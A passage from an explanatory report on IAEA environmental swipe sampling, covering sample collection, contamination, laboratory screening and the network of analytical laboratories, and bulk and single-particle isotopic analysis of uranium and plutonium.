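Later visits need fewer swipes. The guidance suggests one to three samples per inspection, or fewer at small plants, taken at places picked at random from the original list. Inspectors may also add new places. Random selection keeps an operator with something to hide from knowing which surface to clean, as they would if inspectors always returned to the best spot. Inside the cascade halls, inspectors can take samples on every unannounced visit.

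The analysts then compare each new set of particles with both the baseline and the plant's current declaration. If the plant has declared a maximum enrichment of 5%, particles between 0.2% and 5% are expected. A particle at 5.2% might reflect a measurement error or a brief fluctuation. Several at 20%, from places where the baseline had none, would lead the IAEA to investigate. After each visit, the analysts add the results they accept to the baseline.

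The IAEA tested swipe sampling at Capenhurst in England, where the European enrichment company Urenco opened a new centrifuge plant in 1997. Kuhn, Murakami and colleagues describe five rounds of swipes in *Experience With Environmental Swipe Sampling*, the first during commissioning and the others as new cascades started and enrichment rose. According to Boyer and colleagues, the plant held only natural uranium at first, then produced uranium enriched to 3.4% and later to 5.1%. The swipe results followed these changes, and the IAEA could explain the particles that did not fit. The test was favourable because the building was new and the analysts knew what the plant was doing, but it does show that fresh particles reach accessible surfaces soon enough to reveal a change in production.

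Swipes from an older plant are harder to interpret because particles from earlier work remain. A laboratory may find particles with a new composition and conclude that the plant made them since the last visit, even though earlier swipes had just missed them. Anheier and colleagues consider this difficulty in linking swipes to a timeline one of the method's main weaknesses.

### How a sample goes wrong

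If a collector touches a contaminated railing and then picks up a fresh cloth, the glove transfers particles from the railing to the cloth. The same unusual composition may then appear at several points whose only connection is that the inspectors visited them in succession. Each kit has its own gloves, so the composition should disappear with the next kit. If it does not, the source is more likely to be the inspectors' clothing or the plant.

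A blank is a cloth that never touches the plant's surfaces, so any uranium on it comes from the cotton, the packing or the handling. Natural uranium in the cotton distorts results most when a laboratory dissolves the whole cloth and measures the average enrichment. If a cloth picks up 90% enriched uranium but already holds ten times as much natural uranium, the average is 8.8%, and the highly enriched material looks like low-enriched material. Enriched particles that got into the kits during packing would cause a false alarm. Analysts could recognise this contamination if kits from the same batch showed the same composition in unrelated countries.

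A poorly chosen surface can mislead inspectors. Fresh paint or a new floor may yield almost no uranium, which doesn't show whether earlier work took place. A sharp drop from the baseline at the same spot is a warning sign that the surface is new, though it may also mean that somebody has cleaned the place deliberately. A surface can also collect dust from somewhere else. At one centrifuge plant, swipes contained enriched particles that the operator had not declared, and investigators eventually traced them to a closed diffusion plant next door.

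If inspectors swap the forms for samples from the product station and a waste store, a composition typical of the product station appears to come from the waste store. Both results then look wrong for their recorded locations, but each would fit the other location.

Repeated samples expose many of these errors, although a second swipe from the same surface will contain the same stray dust. The IAEA therefore treats a single unexpected particle as a reason to investigate and does not draw conclusions from it alone.

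### Swipes or air collectors

Swipes can also miss activity between inspections. Boyer and colleagues report that the IAEA worries about an operator who makes highly enriched uranium between visits and then cleans up. The agency aims to detect such production within a month, but shipping and analysing a swipe takes at least that long. A machine that sampled the air continuously could catch particles before they settled or left through the ventilation.

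Savannah River and Oak Ridge, two American national laboratories, developed an electrostatic collector for airborne particles. A fan draws in about 300 litres of air a minute. A high-voltage wire gives the particles a negative charge, and positively charged silicon plates then attract them. The researchers tested the collector by releasing uranium in a chamber at 10% and 70% humidity. The plates collected more than 1,000 times as much uranium as pieces of various materials laid out in the chamber, and seemed to work slightly better in humid air.

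The collector would not necessarily be 1,000 times better than a swipe at a real plant, because the test surfaces had collected dust only during the experiment, whereas a ledge in a cascade hall may have collected it for 20 years. The comparison is more relevant to a short secret campaign, when little dust would have time to settle. Boyer and colleagues mention a successful demonstration of the basic machine at Capenhurst, but they considered continuous air sampling unproven in working centrifuge plants because little was known about how often particles escape there and where they go. They had not tested the tamper-resistant version over several months.

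Anheier and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory designed a different machine, which blows air through a slit onto a slowly turning drum. The drum has room for about 160 strips of dust, so at one strip a week it would keep a dated record for three years, which swipes cannot do. A laser instrument kept at the plant could then measure the enrichment of a strip in 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers had modelled the airflow and built a prototype, but had not yet tried it in a plant. The machine is designed to collect particles larger than about a micrometre, because smaller ones tend to follow the air around the drum. Fresh uranyl fluoride particles can be only a tenth of that size, so the machine would depend on their clumping together before they reached it.

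Another weakness of a fixed collector is that the operator knows where it is and could block its inlet, feed it clean air or keep secret work in another room. The Savannah River and Oak Ridge machine therefore records airflow, vibration, light and nearby objects, and switches to a second collecting tube when the particle count changes suddenly. Inspectors with a cloth need no electricity, can choose a surface the operator did not expect, and can sample dust that settled years before they arrived.

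The two methods could be used together, so that an unusual result from a collector would prompt a set of swipes for the laboratories to analyse first. The IAEA already has a partial precedent at the Russian-designed centrifuge plant in Shaanxi, China, where a cellulose swipe sits in a specially installed holder. Cloth remained the standard tool everywhere else. The IAEA collected more than 470 environmental samples in 2021, according to Wagman, and Schoeppner, Dabbs and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards* that the yearly number has grown steadily.

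## Screening samples and sharing them among laboratories

All swipes pass through the IAEA's clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, now called the Environmental Sample Laboratory. On the way, they may go through a radiation check at the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, which the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes as routine for items returning from the field. The Seibersdorf laboratory prepares the sampling kits, screens the used swipes and distributes them to other laboratories, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (1997) explains.

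### Keeping stray dust out

The laboratory covers more than 200 square metres, about half of which meets the Class 100 standard. Staff enter through air showers, which blow loose dust off their clothing. Filters clean the incoming air, and the rooms stay at a slightly higher pressure than their surroundings, so air flows outwards when somebody opens a door.

The precautions guard against contamination from the ordinary nuclear material that the IAEA also handles at Seibersdorf. Inspectors collected over 700 samples of this material in 2021, and one gram of uranium can form 200 billion particles a micrometre across. If a billionth of that gram escaped on a sleeve, it would amount to 200 particles, far more than the few that can decide how the IAEA interprets a swipe.

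A stray particle can reach a cloth while staff are packing the kit or after the used swipe comes back. Contamination after the swipe comes back is harder to recognise, because dust from another country's swipe may fall onto it, and that dust will have the composition of material from a real plant. Measuring the same cloth again would only detect the same particle. A second cloth from the same kit would probably not have it if staff had kept that cloth sealed.

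### Anonymous samples

Staff at Seibersdorf label each swipe with a code that conceals its origin, which protects commercial information. According to Wagman, the code is also meant to keep the analysis independent, because finding particles takes judgement. In one older method, an analyst examines the tracks that particles have left in a plastic film and decides by eye which ones to measure. An analyst who knew that a swipe came from a state under suspicion might search longer or take a doubtful particle more seriously, while one who expected to find nothing might stop early.

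A laboratory that doesn't know where a sample came from cannot tell which results are important. Uranium enriched to 30% is normal at some sites and alarming at others. The IAEA's information analysts, who compare the results with everything else the agency knows about a state, therefore send specific instructions with each sample. These instructions can hint at a swipe's origin. For example, a request to look closely for plutonium suggests a hot cell or a reprocessing site.

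### What screening can detect

Before anyone dissolves a cloth or removes particles from it, the laboratory makes some quick measurements of the whole cloth. The IAEA's 1997 booklet describes three of them in detail:

| Method | Time per sample | What it detects | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma spectrometry | 1 hour | Fission products, irradiated metal, uranium and plutonium | Good for reactor debris, poor for uranium |
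| X-ray fluorescence | 10 minutes | Uranium, plutonium and other elements | About 1 microgram of uranium per square centimetre |
| Alpha and beta counting | 1 hour | Isotopes that emit alpha or beta radiation | Thousandths of a decay per second |

Radioactive isotopes can be identified by the characteristic energies of their gamma rays. The 1997 detector was a germanium crystal inside 10 cm of lead, which kept out most natural radiation, and an automatic changer fed it 15 samples in turn. Caesium-137 and ruthenium-106 are fission products, so they indicate irradiated fuel. Cobalt-60 usually comes from steel that has been inside a reactor, and americium-241 forms when plutonium-241 decays. The amount of each isotope depends partly on how much dust the inspector picked up, so the IAEA was more interested in its ratio to a reference isotope such as caesium-137.

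For X-ray fluorescence, staff leave the cloth in its double bag, which contains the dust. Alpha particles cannot get through the plastic, so staff have to unpack the cloth for the third measurement, alpha counting. This raises the risk of contamination, but alpha counting is much more sensitive than X-ray fluorescence. A sample with an activity of one thousandth of a decay per second produces three or four decays during the hour-long count. About 8,000 micrometre-sized particles of natural uranium would have that activity, as would roughly 90 particles of uranium enriched to 93%. Ordinary dust complicates the count because it contains other alpha emitters, such as polonium-210.

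Screening can reveal reactor debris or a heavy deposit of uranium, but it cannot detect a single highly enriched particle. In 1997 the IAEA used screening results to decide which samples needed detailed analysis. By 2021, according to the IAEA, it was ordering particle analysis of every sample, even those on which screening found nothing. Screening also shows the next laboratory how radioactive a swipe is, which matters most for swipes from hot cells.

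### Choosing the analysis and the laboratories

The detailed analysis takes two forms. In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole swipe and measure the amount and average isotopic composition of its uranium and plutonium. In particle analysis, they find individual uranium or plutonium particles and measure each one. Information analysts use the screening results to assign each sample to at least two laboratories. Each laboratory has its own cloth from the kit, so they can work at the same time.

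When the IAEA uses two laboratories, it often orders bulk analysis from one and particle analysis from the other. The two results should still be consistent. If one laboratory reports that half of the uranium is in particles enriched to 90%, the other should not find an average enrichment of 4%. But bulk analysis cannot confirm a rare particle, because the particle barely changes the average, whether the sample is a cloth or a gram of soil. To check such a finding, the IAEA needs a second particle analysis.

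### How a laboratory joins the network

Most of this work happens outside Seibersdorf, in the Network of Analytical Laboratories, a group of laboratories that the IAEA has qualified to analyse its samples. In its 2025 report, the IAEA counted 26, at the European Commission and in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

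Not every laboratory in the IAEA's network can analyse swipes and other environmental samples, because the IAEA qualifies each laboratory for particular kinds of work. According to SRNL's *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, the Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States, for example, joined in February 2016, and in March 2023 its qualifications covered ordinary nuclear material and support work such as reference materials and quality control.

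A laboratory typically takes two to five years to qualify for the network, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, by three IAEA officials (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). The agency looks for candidates through the programmes under which member states supply it with money, staff and technical help. It wants laboratories that already have suitable buildings, skills and experience, which are hard to acquire quickly. An institute that has worked with grams of uranium for decades may need a new building before it can trust its results on picograms, as the IAEA did.

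Candidates can find their mistakes early, because the IAEA's regular comparison exercises also include laboratories outside the network.

### Tests with a known answer

After laboratories qualify, the IAEA continues to test them by mixing blank cloths and cloths of known content into the batches. These cloths have codes like any other sample, so laboratories cannot take special care over them.

Blanks reveal frequent contamination more easily than occasional contamination. If a laboratory contaminates one sample in 50, ten blanks have only an 18% chance of exposing the problem, and a 95% chance would require about 150. Duplicate analysis helps more in this case. If two laboratories each contaminated one sample in 50 independently, both would contaminate the same sample only once in 2,500 samples, and the stray particles would also have to match for the false results to agree.

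In a comparison round, an organiser sends the same kind of material to many laboratories without telling them its composition. The European Commission's institute for reference materials in Geel, Belgium, has run such rounds for traces of nuclear material since 1996. *NUSIMEP-7* (Truyens, Stefaniak and colleagues, 2011) describes one that tested how well laboratories measure the isotopic ratios of uranium particles. The organisers judged the results against independently certified values, so laboratories that made the same mistake could not pass merely by agreeing with one another.

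A common way to score a result is to divide its distance from the certified value by the combined uncertainty of the two. If the certified enrichment is 4.00 ± 0.01% and a laboratory reports 4.20 ± 0.05%, the combined uncertainty is √(0.05² + 0.01²), or 0.051. The score is about 4, so the result is almost certainly wrong. If the laboratory had reported the same value with an uncertainty of 0.20, it would have passed. The score therefore tests whether a laboratory estimates its uncertainty realistically. A separate limit on the size of the uncertainty is needed to rule out results whose uncertainty is realistic but too large for them to be useful.

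### When two laboratories disagree

The same calculation helps when two laboratories report different values for material that is plentiful on both cloths. If one finds a main cluster of particles at 4.0% and the other at 4.2%, each with an uncertainty of 0.05 percentage points, the gap is 2.8 times the combined uncertainty. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 200 comparisons, so one laboratory has probably made an error. The IAEA can check how each did on recent control samples, ask both to review their measurements, and give a third laboratory one of the remaining cloths.

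Two laboratories can disagree about rare particles without either making an error. If a surface leaves an average of one unusual particle on each cloth, distributed at random, each cloth has a 37% chance of holding none. When two laboratories each analyze a different cloth and miss no particles, both will find an unusual particle 40% of the time and only one will find it 47% of the time, so disagreement is the most likely outcome.

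A third laboratory may not resolve this, because its cloth could also be empty. Several empty cloths would not refute the first finding, but they would make contamination more likely. The IAEA then has to check the control swipes and what else the first laboratory was handling that week, or send inspectors back to wipe the same place and its surroundings.

### More samples than the laboratories can handle

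Inspectors took 550 environmental samples in 1996, the first year of routine sampling. Balsley and colleagues reported in 2024 that the yearly number had doubled over the previous decade, from about 300 to about 600. The IAEA also gives a figure of 600 for 2023.

Laboratory capacity did not keep up with the number of samples. Seibersdorf can analyse no more than 20% of the environmental samples, and in 2021, when inspectors collected over 470, sixteen outside laboratories did about 80% of the analysis. Balsley and colleagues report that the network grew very little over the decade in which the number of samples doubled. They had a reason to stress the shortage, since they were asking member states for help, but the IAEA's published sample counts support their claim that demand grew.

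If Seibersdorf takes 120 of 600 samples a year and the same sixteen laboratories share the other 480, with two analyzing each sample, each laboratory would have to do about 60 analyses a year. Particle analysis usually takes a few days, but bulk analysis takes three to four weeks on average, so a team that analyzed bulk samples one at a time would complete about 15 a year. Laboratories therefore have to process samples in parallel, and a broken instrument at one of them can delay dozens of samples.

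In 2024 the IAEA took a month longer on average to process a sample fully than in 2019, a delay that Balsley and colleagues attribute mainly to the laboratory network's limited throughput. The extra month does little harm when inspectors are looking for evidence of past work, because uranium's isotopic ratio will not change in the meantime. It matters much more at a working enrichment plant, where swipe sampling was already too slow to meet the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting secret production.

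The agency now tracks every stage of collection, transport and analysis to find the causes of delay. It has also asked existing members for more capacity and is looking for new laboratories, especially for bulk and uranium particle analysis. Qualification takes two to five years, so a laboratory that applied in 2024 would start work between 2026 and 2029.

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives a total of nearly 1,000 samples for 2025, taken from a video shown at the symposium in November 2026, but does not separate swipes from ordinary nuclear material. Inspectors collected 1,165 samples of both kinds in 2023. If the new figure also covers both, collection fell by about a seventh in two years. If it covers only environmental samples, their number rose by two-thirds. The first reading fits the earlier totals better,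 since inspectors also collected about 1,170 samples of both kinds in 2021.

### Laboratories that belong to governments

Outside laboratories do most of the work, so the IAEA's results depend on a small group of states. All five recognised nuclear powers have laboratories in the network. By SRNL's count, six of the laboratories belong to the US Department of Energy, which also maintains American nuclear weapons, and a seventh belongs to the US armed forces. These seven make up about a quarter of the network, though at least one of them does not analyse swipes.

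Governments also pay for some of the analysis. The UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021-2024* lists more than 35 tasks, including routine work by two British laboratories. Britain contributed over £5 million in money and services to these tasks over three years. If a large contributor withdrew, the IAEA could not quickly replace its laboratories.

A state under investigation might reasonably fear that a laboratory would falsify a result to suit its government. The code makes this difficult, because the laboratory doesn't officially know whose sample it has. If it invented a particle, it would have to make the particle plausible for a plant it could not identify, and the second laboratory would not find a match. However, honest laboratories often disagree about rare particles, so the IAEA could not recognise the forgery from the disagreement alone. It would have to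 treat the particle as an unconfirmed finding and look for more.

Hiding evidence would be easier, because a laboratory that left a rare particle out of its report would look just like one whose cloth had none. The second laboratory might still find such a particle, but in the example above its cloth would contain none 37% of the time. Using two laboratories gives stronger protection when they answer to rival governments, which are unlikely to want the same false result. Two laboratories from one country, or from close allies, would offer less reassurance to a state that distrusts both.

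The other fear is that a laboratory would pass what it learns about a plant to its country's intelligence service. The protections against this are weaker, because a service that knew roughly what a plant made and when inspectors had been there might match a swipe to the plant by the composition of the dust. Duplicate analysis increases this risk because it gives the material to two laboratories instead of one.

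The IAEA could stop using outside laboratories by doing all the analysis at Seibersdorf, but that would require at least five times its present capacity. Individual analysts could still leak results, and the agency's safeguards staff came from 95 countries in 2023.

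## Measuring all the material on a swipe together

Bulk analysis destroys the swipe, because chemists have to burn the cloth and dissolve the ash before they can measure anything. According to Bostick and Hexel (2016), *Environmental Swipe (ES) Streamline Protocol*, a used swipe usually carries 10 to 1,000 nanograms of uranium and at most 10 picograms of plutonium. A nanogram is a billionth of a gram, or 1,000 picograms. The cloth also brings in grease, iron, lead and ordinary dust, and most of the work is removing them.

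### From cloth to solution

Bostick and Hexel describe Oak Ridge's procedure for IAEA samples, in which chemists first heat the folded swipe in a furnace until only ash remains. At Savannah River, Armstrong, Ticknor and colleagues raised the temperature in steps from 150 to 550 °C over about a day (*Rapid separation and purification of uranium and plutonium from dilute-matrix samples*). Cotton ash is so light that a little static electricity scatters it, so material can escape or reach a neighbouring sample at this stage.

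Chemists dissolve the ash in nitric and hydrofluoric acid, then evaporate the liquid and redissolve the residue several times to drive off the hydrofluoric acid. They add a known amount of a rare isotope, called a spike, and pass the solution through columns of resin that retain uranium and plutonium while lead, mercury and tungsten wash through. Oak Ridge stacks two cartridges, one for each element, and separates them before rinsing out their contents, while Savannah River uses a single column that holds both elements. Hydrobromic acid changes the electric charge of the plutonium so that the resin releases it, and dilute hydrochloric acid then releases the uranium.

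Uranium and plutonium have to be separated because a uranium-238 atom that picks up a hydrogen atom has a mass of 239, the same as plutonium-239. Suppose a swipe holds 5 nanograms of uranium and one uranium atom in a million picks up hydrogen inside the instrument. The false signal would equal 5 femtograms of plutonium-239 (a femtogram is a thousandth of a picogram). That is about 60 times the smallest amount the IAEA's laboratory can detect.

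### Isotope dilution

The instruments measure ratios between isotopes much better than they measure amounts. Isotope dilution turns a ratio into an amount by using the spike as a yardstick. Suppose the sample contains N atoms of uranium-238 and the chemist adds S atoms of uranium-233, which natural uranium does not contain in any useful quantity. No spike is perfectly pure, so let it bring r atoms of uranium-238 with each atom of uranium-233. After mixing, the solution holds N + rS atoms of uranium-238 and S atoms of uranium-233, and the instrument measures the ratio R between them:

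R = (N + rS) / S = N/S + r

Rearranging gives the number of atoms that came from the sample:

N = S × (R − r)

To work in grams, the chemist multiplies by the ratio of the atomic masses, and if only a fraction f of the dissolved swipe received the spike, divides by f:

mass of uranium-238 = mass of spike × (R − r) × (238.05 / 233.04) / f

Armstrong and colleagues added 0.5 nanograms of uranium-233 to their samples. If a chemist adds that much to half of a dissolved swipe, measures a ratio of 4.9, and uses a spike so pure that r is negligible, that half contains 0.5 × 4.9 × 1.0215 = 2.5 nanograms of uranium-238, and the whole swipe held 5 nanograms. The chemist can use the other half, which has no added uranium-233, to measure the uranium's own isotopic composition.

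Once the spike has mixed completely with the sample, later losses do not affect the result. If the column loses a third of the uranium, it loses a third of both isotopes and R stays the same. But the formula cannot correct for ash that blew away before the chemist added the spike, or for a badly measured spike. In one swipe with a large amount of plutonium, uncertainty in the mass of the spike accounted for 80% of the uncertainty in the plutonium-239 result.

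That figure comes from *A new era of plutonium assay and isotope ratio measurements* (2023), by Konegger-Kappel, Koepf and colleagues at the IAEA's own laboratory. The paper also describes the error that occurs when a sample already contains the spike isotope. The laboratory used to spike with plutonium-242, which reactors make in small quantities. One archived swipe held 3 picograms of it, which the analysts had counted as part of the spike, so R and every amount calculated from it were too low. When the laboratory measured the swipe again with plutonium-244, which reactors hardly produce, it found 50 picograms of plutonium in total, 21% more than before.

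Analysts could avoid this mistake by also measuring an unspiked portion, but that used up scarce material and doubled the work. The IAEA began developing a better spike in 1991. A Russian institute purified 880 micrograms of plutonium-244 for it by electromagnetic separation, the principle behind Iraq's calutrons, in two rounds in 2012 and 2014. Seibersdorf has used the spike routinely since 2019, and Konegger-Kappel and colleagues credit it with halving the time for analysis and reporting.

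### Counting the atoms

Two kinds of instrument can measure the ratios. In thermal ionisation mass spectrometry, the analyst puts the purified element on a thin metal filament and heats it until atoms leave the surface as ions. In plasma mass spectrometry, the instrument sprays the solution into extremely hot argon, which turns the atoms into ions. In both, a magnet then separates the ions by mass and detectors count them.

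In the 1990s the IAEA relied on thermal ionisation, which needs a very pure sample. At Savannah River, analysts still loaded each plutonium sample by hand. Plasma instruments can process a series of samples automatically and are more sensitive, especially for uranium. Boulyga, Koepf and colleagues (2016), in *Uranium isotope analysis by MC-ICP-MS in sub-ng sized samples*, checked the IAEA's plasma method against the older one on material from a laboratory comparison before applying it to swipes. However, the hot argon in the plasma also combines with impurities such as lead, with which it can form an ion of mass 244, the same mass as the plutonium spike. The IAEA added a detector that measures a related lead ion at mass 246, so that analysts can calculate the false part of the signal and subtract it.

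Oak Ridge needs about 15 days to prepare a swipe for the instrument. Bostick and Hexel tested a one-day method from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in which analysts soak the cloth in ammonium carbonate and hydrogen peroxide and measure the liquid. It extracted about as much uranium from blank cotton as the full procedure did. But salt from the liquid clogged the sensitive version of the instrument almost at once, and the analysts could not measure the minor isotopes without that version. The method also leaves out plutonium.

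Unpurified samples may still be good enough for a quick check of uranium. Scott, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Uranium isotopic analysis in unpurified solutions by ICP-MS*, measured the uranium-235 to uranium-238 ratio in dissolved mine waste to within 1% of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish natural uranium from uranium whose ratio someone has clearly altered, although they tested a rock sample, not a swipe.

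### The uranium in clean cotton

Cotton plants take up uranium from soil and water, so even an unused swipe contains some. This background, more than the instrument, sets the limit for uranium:

| What the laboratory measured | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge's chemicals and equipment, with no cloth | 0.03 nanograms |
| Smallest amount Oak Ridge can tell from that | 0.06 nanograms |
| Six blank swipes from one selected batch, Oak Ridge, 2015 | 1.65 ± 0.21 nanograms |
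| Three more from the same batch, 2016 | 1.8 to 1.9 nanograms |
| Six blank swipes, Savannah River | 4.77 ± 0.97 nanograms |

An analyst can subtract the average blank, but not the variation between cloths. For the selected batch, the ±0.21 covers two standard deviations. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the dust must add about 0.3 nanograms before the analyst can be confident that it added anything. That is five times the limit without a cloth, and equals about 60 natural uranium particles a micrometre across. With cloths as variable as those at Savannah River, the threshold would be several times higher.

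Oak Ridge also tried other fabrics. A carbon tissue held only about 0.44 nanograms, but it might tear on a rough surface. Coated fibreglass held about 10 nanograms. An activated carbon cloth shed so much dust that the chemists gave up on it.

### What the average hides

Suppose a swipe holds 5 nanograms of natural uranium, from the cotton and from ordinary dust, and one particle of 90% enriched uranium weighing 1 picogram, which would be about 0.6 micrometres across. The average share of uranium-235 by weight is

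(5,000 × 0.711% + 1 × 90%) / 5,001 = 0.729%

The average has risen by a fortieth of its value. Oak Ridge's six blanks from 2015 had an uncertainty of 2.3% in their uranium-235 ratio, so this shift would barely have stood out from clean cotton. The three later blanks agreed with one another to about 0.3%, and a measurement that good would probably reveal it. But the analyst still would not know what had caused it, as other additions to the same 5 nanograms show:

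| Added to 5 nanograms of natural uranium | Average uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.711% |
| 1 picogram at 90% | 0.729% |
| 27 picograms at 4% | 0.729% |
| 5 picograms at 90% (one particle a micrometre across) | 0.80% |
| 100 picograms at 90% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 picograms at 90% | 15.6% |

The second and third cases give the same average, though one is a single particle that could be weapon-grade material and the other is about five particles of ordinary reactor fuel. In the last case, even 200 particles of 90% enriched uranium, each about a micrometre across, leave the average below 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium.

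The same effect appeared in the Savannah River experiment. Armstrong and colleagues loaded clean swipes with 27 nanograms of uranium that was half uranium-235. They correctly recovered the total, about 33 nanograms including the uranium already in the cotton, but the average enrichment came out at about 43%. They could account for the difference because they knew what they had put on the cloth, which an analyst measuring an inspector's swipe would not know.

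Uranium-236 is partly an exception, because cotton contains almost none. Oak Ridge's later blanks contained roughly one atom of it for every million of uranium-238. If a swipe with 5 nanograms of natural uranium picked up 100 picograms of uranium containing 1% uranium-236, the ratio would rise to about 200 in a million. Bulk analysis can therefore detect reactor uranium even when the enrichment looks unremarkable, but it cannot identify the particles that carried it.

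### Why plutonium is different

Cotton's plutonium background is much lower than its uranium background. In 45 blank swipes that Konegger-Kappel and colleagues analysed over a year, the signal at the mass of plutonium-239 averaged the equivalent of 0.05 femtograms, some 30 million times less than the uranium in the same kind of cloth. Part of that signal may have come from other ions. The laboratory can detect 0.08 femtograms of plutonium-239, compared with 0.43 with the old spike, and 0.04 to 0.05 femtograms each of plutonium-240, plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. These limits are for a whole swipe and are ten times higher if the laboratory uses a tenth of the solution.

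The detection limit is about 200,000 atoms of plutonium-239. The instrument registers around 2% of the atoms it receives, so it would still count about 4,000 of them. These counts are hard to distinguish from the background, which is why the purity of the spike mattered so much. If one atom in 10,000 of a 13-picogram spike were plutonium-239, the spike alone would add 1.3 femtograms. Measuring plutonium precisely also requires more of it than detecting it does. The uncertainty is typically under 2.5% above 20 femtograms, but it reached 17% for 8 femtograms of plutonium-242.

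The bulk detection limit of 0.08 femtograms of plutonium is equivalent to a solid sphere of plutonium dioxide about 25 nanometres across. In 1997 the IAEA said that laboratories could measure single particles as small as 0.1 micrometres, four times that width, though with reduced precision. If a swipe carried 100 plutonium particles, each 50 nanometres across, a search for single particles might miss them all. Together they would contain about 66 femtograms of plutonium, roughly 800 times the bulk limit. Plutonium from a splash of acid that dried as a thin film might form no distinct particles, but a chemist who dissolves the cloth would still collect it.

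Films and splashes are likely in hot cells, where operators dissolve irradiated material. A chemist can dissolve a highly radioactive swipe from a hot cell, work with a small portion of the solution, and let the fission products wash through the column, but an analyst looking for single particles has to handle the radioactive dust itself.

The amounts of uranium and plutonium also help show whether someone has separated plutonium. In spent fuel from a power reactor, plutonium is roughly 1% of the uranium by weight. A swipe with 100 nanograms of uranium and 1 nanogram of plutonium therefore fits unprocessed fuel, while one with 1 nanogram of plutonium and only the 2 nanograms of uranium already in the cotton suggests separation. The IAEA is also interested in the ratio of americium to plutonium in such samples, which can help date the material.

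Averaging remains a problem even without a background. If declared work left 100 picograms of plutonium with 25% plutonium-240, and secret work left 1 picogram with 5%, the average would be 24.8%. In a hot cell with a long history of declared plutonium work, a small amount of bomb-grade material could therefore go undetected.

### When to ask for both

For a routine visit to an enrichment plant that handles no plutonium, inspectors can settle the main question with particle analysis, and bulk analysis adds little. A very radioactive hot-cell swipe is better suited to bulk analysis. Laboratories should do both when a site's history is unknown, when uranium enrichment and plutonium work could have taken place in the same buildings, or when one result has two possible explanations.

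An average enrichment of 4%, for example, could come from ordinary fuel dust or from a little highly enriched uranium mixed with natural uranium. Measuring a few dozen particles would usually show which it is. Bulk analysis can also detect material that the particle search missed. If the dissolved cloth contains a picogram of plutonium and the particle search found none, the plutonium is probably in a film or in grains too small to find, or the two cloths picked up different dust.

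That last possibility exists because each method normally uses its own swipe. If only one swipe is left, the particle search should come first, because analysts cannot recover particles once they have dissolved the swipe. They can shake or suck particles off and then dissolve what remains, though the measured amount will be too low.

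## Measuring single particles

Measuring particles one at a time can reveal a small amount of highly enriched uranium that might be averaged out if the whole swipe were dissolved. The analyst has to find the uranium first, because a swipe holds millions of dust grains and perhaps only a few thousand of them contain uranium. Laboratories working for the IAEA mostly use two methods. In fission-track analysis, neutrons from a reactor split some of the uranium atoms, and the fragments mark a plastic sheet. In secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS), a beam of ions scans the dust and knocks off atoms, which the instrument sorts by mass.

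### Fission tracks

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a slow neutron, it usually splits, and the two fragments fly apart with enough energy to leave a line of damage in nearby plastic, called a fission track. Slow neutrons hardly ever split uranium-238, so the tracks show where the uranium-235 is. Lehto, Lipponen and Zilliacus (2003), in *Development of methods for isotopic analysis of uranium containing particles*, describe trying the method at VTT, a Finnish research centre, on IAEA test swipes carrying known particles. They worked in this order:

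1. They burned part of the swipe at 800 °C and dispersed the ash in ethanol with ultrasound.
2. They mixed in collodion, a liquid that dries to a clear film, and spread drops of the mixture on a polycarbonate sheet.
3. They irradiated the sheet in a research reactor for an hour.
4. They floated the film off in hot water and etched the plastic in potassium hydroxide for 15 minutes, which widens the tracks until a microscope can show them.
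5. They matched each cluster of tracks to a spot in the film and cut out that spot with a razor knife.
6. They dissolved the film and measured the uranium in a plasma mass spectrometer.

Laboratories that do this routinely usually measure the particle by thermal ionisation instead.

The Finnish reactor supplied 1.2 trillion neutrons per square centimetre per second, which splits about 2.5 of every million uranium-235 nuclei in an hour. A natural uranium particle a micrometre across holds 92 million of these nuclei, so about 230 split. In a particle of the same size enriched to 90%, about 29,000 split, leaving a much denser cluster of fission tracks. But a 90% enriched particle only 0.2 micrometres across contains as much uranium-235 as the natural one, so its cluster would look the same.

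The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) sorts the particles by enrichment using etching time, because denser tracks appear sooner. According to JAEA's *Selective Detection of Ultra-Fine Particles Containing Highly Enriched Uranium* (2008), 60 minutes of etching reveals mainly particles above 25% enrichment and 100 minutes reveals those above 10%. Analysts distinguish a small, highly enriched particle from a large, slightly enriched one by comparing their sizes. If two particles produce similar numbers of tracks, the smaller one is more highly enriched. Filtering the dust to a roughly uniform size beforehand makes the comparison easier.

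The method therefore favours enriched particles, which helps inspectors looking for hidden enrichment but makes the selected particles a poor guide to the whole population. If half of the measured particles are highly enriched, the share on the cloth may still be far below half.

Thermal ionisation is very precise, but cutting out the particles is slow, and a set can take weeks or months. To speed this up, *Revisiting the fission track method for the analysis of particles* (2017) automated several steps and replaced the razor with a laser. Another approach needs no reactor. In *Investigation of Uranium Isotopic Signatures in Real-Life Particles from a Nuclear Facility*, analysts picked out particles under an electron microscope and then measured them by thermal ionisation.

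### Scanning the dust with an ion beam

For SIMS, the analyst uses a vacuum impactor to suck dust off the cloth and deposit it on a graphite disc about 25 mm across. An oxygen ion beam then scans the disc one small field at a time. Some of the atoms it knocks off leave as ions, which a magnet separates by mass. Software maps the uranium-235 and uranium-238 signals to find each particle's position and approximate enrichment. *Direct, Uncorrected, Molecule-Free Analysis of 236U from Uranium-Bearing Particles with NAUTILUS* (Willingham, Groopman and colleagues, 2018) reports that a full scan takes 8 to 10 hours, because a disc has hundreds to thousands of fields.

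The analyst next selects particles and returns to each with a narrower beam. In *Multiple ion counting measurement strategies by SIMS*, Hedberg, Peres and colleagues (2015) swept the beam over a square 10 micrometres wide around each particle for about 12 minutes. At the Joint Research Centre, both steps together take less than 24 hours, and the laboratory can analyse at most about 100 samples a year.

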